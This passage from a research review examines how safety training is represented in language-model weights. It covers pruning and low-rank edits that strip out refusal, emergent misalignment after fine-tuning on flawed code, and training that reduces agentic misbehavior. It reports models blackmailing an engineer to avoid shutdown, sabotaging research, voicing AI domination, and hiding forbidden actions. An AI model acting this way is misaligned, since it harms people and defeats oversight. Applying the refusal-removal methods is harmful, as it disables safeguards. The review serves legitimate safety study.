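| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
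| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

The top quarter of directions and the random quarter contain about the same share of the new update, measured by its squared size, but the top quarter usually has more effect on behavior. In the two smallest models, this is true for both mathematics and harm. In the smallest Qwen model, for example, the top quarter preserves 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harm, compared with 21% and 19% for the random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training of any kind has more effect along the top directions, so they aren't specific to safety.

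The three larger models fit that conclusion less well. In those models, the top quarter preserves 32% to 36% of the rise in harm, compared with 4% to 12% for the random quarter, but the differences in mathematics are only about one percentage point, too small to interpret with confidence. Still, these results don't show that the subspace helps useful and harmful learning equally.

A defense would more likely remove the candidate subspace from the new update and keep the orthogonal part. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this after training on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers. As they removed more directions, harm and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones and didn't reduce harm any faster. In two models, general knowledge and refusals of harmless requests changed little, so the fall in harm didn't come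 from a general loss of ability or from refusing everything.

One weakness of the study is that the alignment update contains everything a company taught the model after the initial training. In the smallest Qwen model, that included raising mathematics accuracy from 21% to 47%, so the top directions unsurprisingly matter for mathematics too. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate safety by fine-tuning two of the base models only on safe answers, and found much the same pattern. But this training taught little safety, lowering Llama 2's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the company's chat version.

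They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap:

overlap = sum of squared dot products between the two sets of directions / number of directions in the smaller set

The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap strongly, since one adds safety and the other removes it. That pair did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the mathematics update and the harmful update overlapped most, but both also started from the same chat model and used the same training settings.

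### Weights that refusal depends on

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that two Llama 2 chat models need to refuse harmful requests. They scored each weight's importance to refusing and to following ordinary instructions, then pruned those that mattered only for refusing. Orgad and colleagues later adapted this method to find the weights behind harmful answers.

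Pruning less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model made it comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The compliance figure may be too high, because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without refusal wording as compliance, even if it was useless.

The result depended on protecting the weights that ordinary tasks need. When Wei and colleagues pruned the weights with the highest scores for refusal without this protection, accuracy fell to about 35%. Many of the most important weights for refusal are therefore general-purpose, which agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues. The researchers could identify the weights specific to refusal only after excluding the general-purpose ones.

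Wei and colleagues could also separate refusal using directions, so the two studies don't disagree simply because one looked at weights and the other at subspaces. They recorded each matrix's outputs as the model refused requests and as it followed ordinary instructions, and found the main directions for each. They then removed only the part of the refusal directions that lay outside the ordinary ones:

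removed part = (I − projection onto ordinary directions) × projection onto refusal directions × weights

When six refusal directions were removed from each matrix and 96 ordinary directions were protected, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 97% with an optimized suffix. Its accuracy was still 58%. Removing only the top refusal direction, with no directions protected, cut accuracy to 38%.

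Linear directions can thus separate refusal from ordinary abilities, at least in one finished model. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from a weight update rather than from the model's activity during refusals, and they did not include a step to exclude what other tasks need.

Freezing the weights that refusal depends on did not reliably protect it from fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as most important for safety, then fine-tuned the model on small sets of harmless instructions. After training on 10 examples, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests if all its weights could change, and 23% if about two thirds of them were frozen. After 100 examples, the figures were 94% and 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

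### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared neurons before and after safety training. They used a restricted kind of training that could only multiply each neuron's activation by a learned factor, so that each neuron kept its original meaning. In three models with about 7 billion parameters, they scored every neuron by how much its activation changed:

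change score = √[average of (activation after safety training − activation before)²]

They then took the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, between 3% and 6% of the total, and copied their activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it wrote each token. This reproduced at least 90% of the safety improvement. It also worked on several sets of harmful requests that the researchers hadn't used to find the neurons. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

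Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with training for other goals. The neurons that changed most in training for helpfulness were largely the same as those for safety, with about 15,000 in both sets. If each set contained 20,000, the Jaccard index would be 60%. The scores for reasoning were much less correlated with those for safety, so the overlap can't be due only to neurons with large activations, which might score highly after any kind of training.

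The two kinds of training changed the shared neurons in different ways. When Chen and colleagues gave a safety-trained Llama 2 the helpful model's activations for these neurons, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points, but so did its harm score, by 9.7. Giving the helpful model the safety-trained model's activations lowered its harm score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Results were similar for two other models, and in one of them this second substitution lowered harm by 11.9 points and helpfulness by only 1.1.

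This may help explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can accompany safety training. The high overlap correctly suggests that training for one goal will affect the other, but it doesn't show whether the effect will be good or bad. The same was true in the linear example, where two tasks could depend on a shared direction with opposite signs. The overlap also doesn't determine the size of the loss. In two of the models, the safety activations lowered helpfulness by much less than the helpful activations had raised it, but in the third they lowered it by slightly more (2.9 points against 2.1).

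### Fitting the results together

Ponkshe's method ranks directions by how much of an update lies along them. The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned to stop harmful answers make up only about 0.0005% of a model. Unless safety training changed them far more than other weights, they would account for a tiny part of the update, so a ranking by size would miss them. They are also scattered across the model, so they needn't form a subspace with only a few directions. The dominant directions of an update can therefore be general-purpose even if some individual weights are quite specific to harmful answers.

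The studies also differ in what they test. Pruning shows which weights a finished model needs for a given behavior, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether one region of the weights controls how later training can affect safety. Wei's freezing experiment illustrates the difference. Removing under 3% of the weights disabled refusal, but freezing two thirds of the weights during later training did not preserve it.

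Ponkshe and colleagues found that the activations for mathematics problems and harmful requests varied along much the same directions. Sometimes these overlapped more than the activations for two sets of harmful requests did. But a refusal direction is a difference between average activations, and two sets of activations can have different averages even if they vary along the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a particular model, and dispute only that this reveals a stable subspace that developers could protect during further training.

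### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment and published an account in *Nature* in 2026. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the code alone wasn't the cause.

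In the linear example, training on one case also changes any other case that shares a direction with it. Emergent misalignment looks like an unwanted form of the same transfer, and the shared part might be a representation of character. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked emergent misalignment to "persona features" in the model's activations, including one for a toxic character. Strengthening a feature like that makes many kinds of bad answer more likely. Training may produce that change more easily than a rule to give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else.

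Soligo and colleagues also found shared features in activations, and Fierro and Roger found that the weight changes that cause emergent misalignment line up with shared directions. If training on different subjects strengthens the same features, the weights that produce those features should matter whatever the training subject.

### Pruning before the harmful training

Orgad and colleagues tested this in the same three models they had used to study harmful answers. They used three sets of training examples: bad medical advice, encouragement of extreme sports, and risky financial advice. For each set, they fine-tuned a copy of the model and collected its bad answers. They then pruned the weights in the original model that supported those answers but mattered little for ordinary instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned the pruned model on the same set or a different one, and asked it general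 questions.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if a judge model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and if it was not about the training topic. Without the last condition, a model that gave bad medical advice to everyone would seem broadly misaligned.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model when the researchers used the same subject to choose which weights to prune and to train the model. It also helped in most cases when the subjects differed. For example, an unpruned model trained on bad medical advice told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him to gain leverage, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy.

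The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior. Another judge scored how strongly each model's answers showed it, from 0 to 10, on 1,000 prompts from the subject of the training. Models without the harmful training scored close to zero, and those with it scored high, whether or not the researchers had pruned them. The researchers had used the same prompts to choose which weights to prune, which makes the test demanding in one way, because any damage from pruning should be greatest on those prompts. New medical questions would better test whether the pruned model had learned to give bad medical advice in general or only to answer familiar prompts badly.

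This result differs from that of Wei's freezing experiment, in which training easily removed refusal even though the protected weights were frozen. A plausible explanation is that the harmful training rewards only the narrow behavior, so a pruned model can learn to give bad medical advice without rebuilding whatever spreads misbehavior to other subjects. The examples in Wei's experiment didn't require the loss of refusal either, but training could still make the model comply by changing the weights that weren't frozen.

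The weights for the three subjects overlapped more with each other than with weights for trivia questions. As with harmful answers, protecting ordinary abilities may explain some of this contrast, so the transfer between subjects is better evidence of sharing than the overlap is. Pruning random weights of similar size didn't reduce emergent misalignment, so the choice of weights mattered.

Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by less. Complying with a request for malware and volunteering cruel advice about a marriage therefore seem to rely on largely different weights, which counts against the idea that one mechanism produces every kind of bad behavior. Pruning also had some side effects. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the weights chosen from the extreme-sports examples substantially reduced coding ability.

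### Does good behavior spread in the same way?

If training on a few kinds of bad advice can make a model broadly worse, training on a few kinds of good behavior might make it broadly better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that the company's models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

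The most obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in the three scenarios after several kinds of training.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
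| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Demonstrations of good behavior had little effect by themselves, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. Examples of an AI advising a user worked just as well with far less text, although the AI in them never had to act in a dilemma of its own.

The advice examples had a larger advantage on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior on the audit, while the model trained on the advice examples got the best overall score of the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can therefore be risky, because it hides a problem while leaving most of it in place. They report a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that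 was trained on dilemmas like these. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations very different from those dilemmas.

The content of the answers affected how far the training spread more than the examples' difference from the test did. For the advice examples, a model wrote each answer and then revised it to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, training on the same kind of examples only reduced misbehavior from 22% to 19%.

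Reasons may matter for emergent misalignment too. In Betley's experiment, training on flawed code caused broad misbehavior when the assistant hid the flaws, but not when the user had a legitimate reason to want them. A model trained on examples of avoiding blackmail can learn a narrow rule for one kind of scenario. If the examples also explain why blackmail is wrong, that rule isn't enough to produce the explanations, so training may have to change something more general.

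Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large collection of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't written to resemble the blackmail test. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is worth checking for any new method. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 on AI agents that devised training against ten kinds of misbehavior, it hadn't tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

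The stories may work by changing how the model predicts an AI character will behave. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that some of the effect of its safety training was specific to the Claude character, and that when the model played another character, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about AIs, perhaps from science fiction. That would fit the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, but Kutasov and colleagues tested behavior and didn't look for persona features inside the model.

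The effects of safety training can also depend on the format of the training examples. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, and the company now thinks this largely explains why the models behaved badly as agents. Adding descriptions of software tools to the chats substantially reduced misbehavior in the agent scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. The model apparently hadn't applied what it learned in chats to situations that differed only in appearance.

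These successes haven't solved the general problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. One reason he gives for studying models' internals is to predict how training will shape their alignment. He also notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading a model's text.

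Orgad's pruning test could help explain why only some safety training generalizes. Researchers could find the weights that support good advice about ethical dilemmas, prune them, and then train the model on the advice examples. If the model still learned to give good advice but no longer behaved better as an agent, the improvement in its behavior as an agent would depend on a small set of shared weights, as emergent misalignment seems to. Repeating the test with the blackmail scenarios might show whether training on them changes different weights or the same ones too little.
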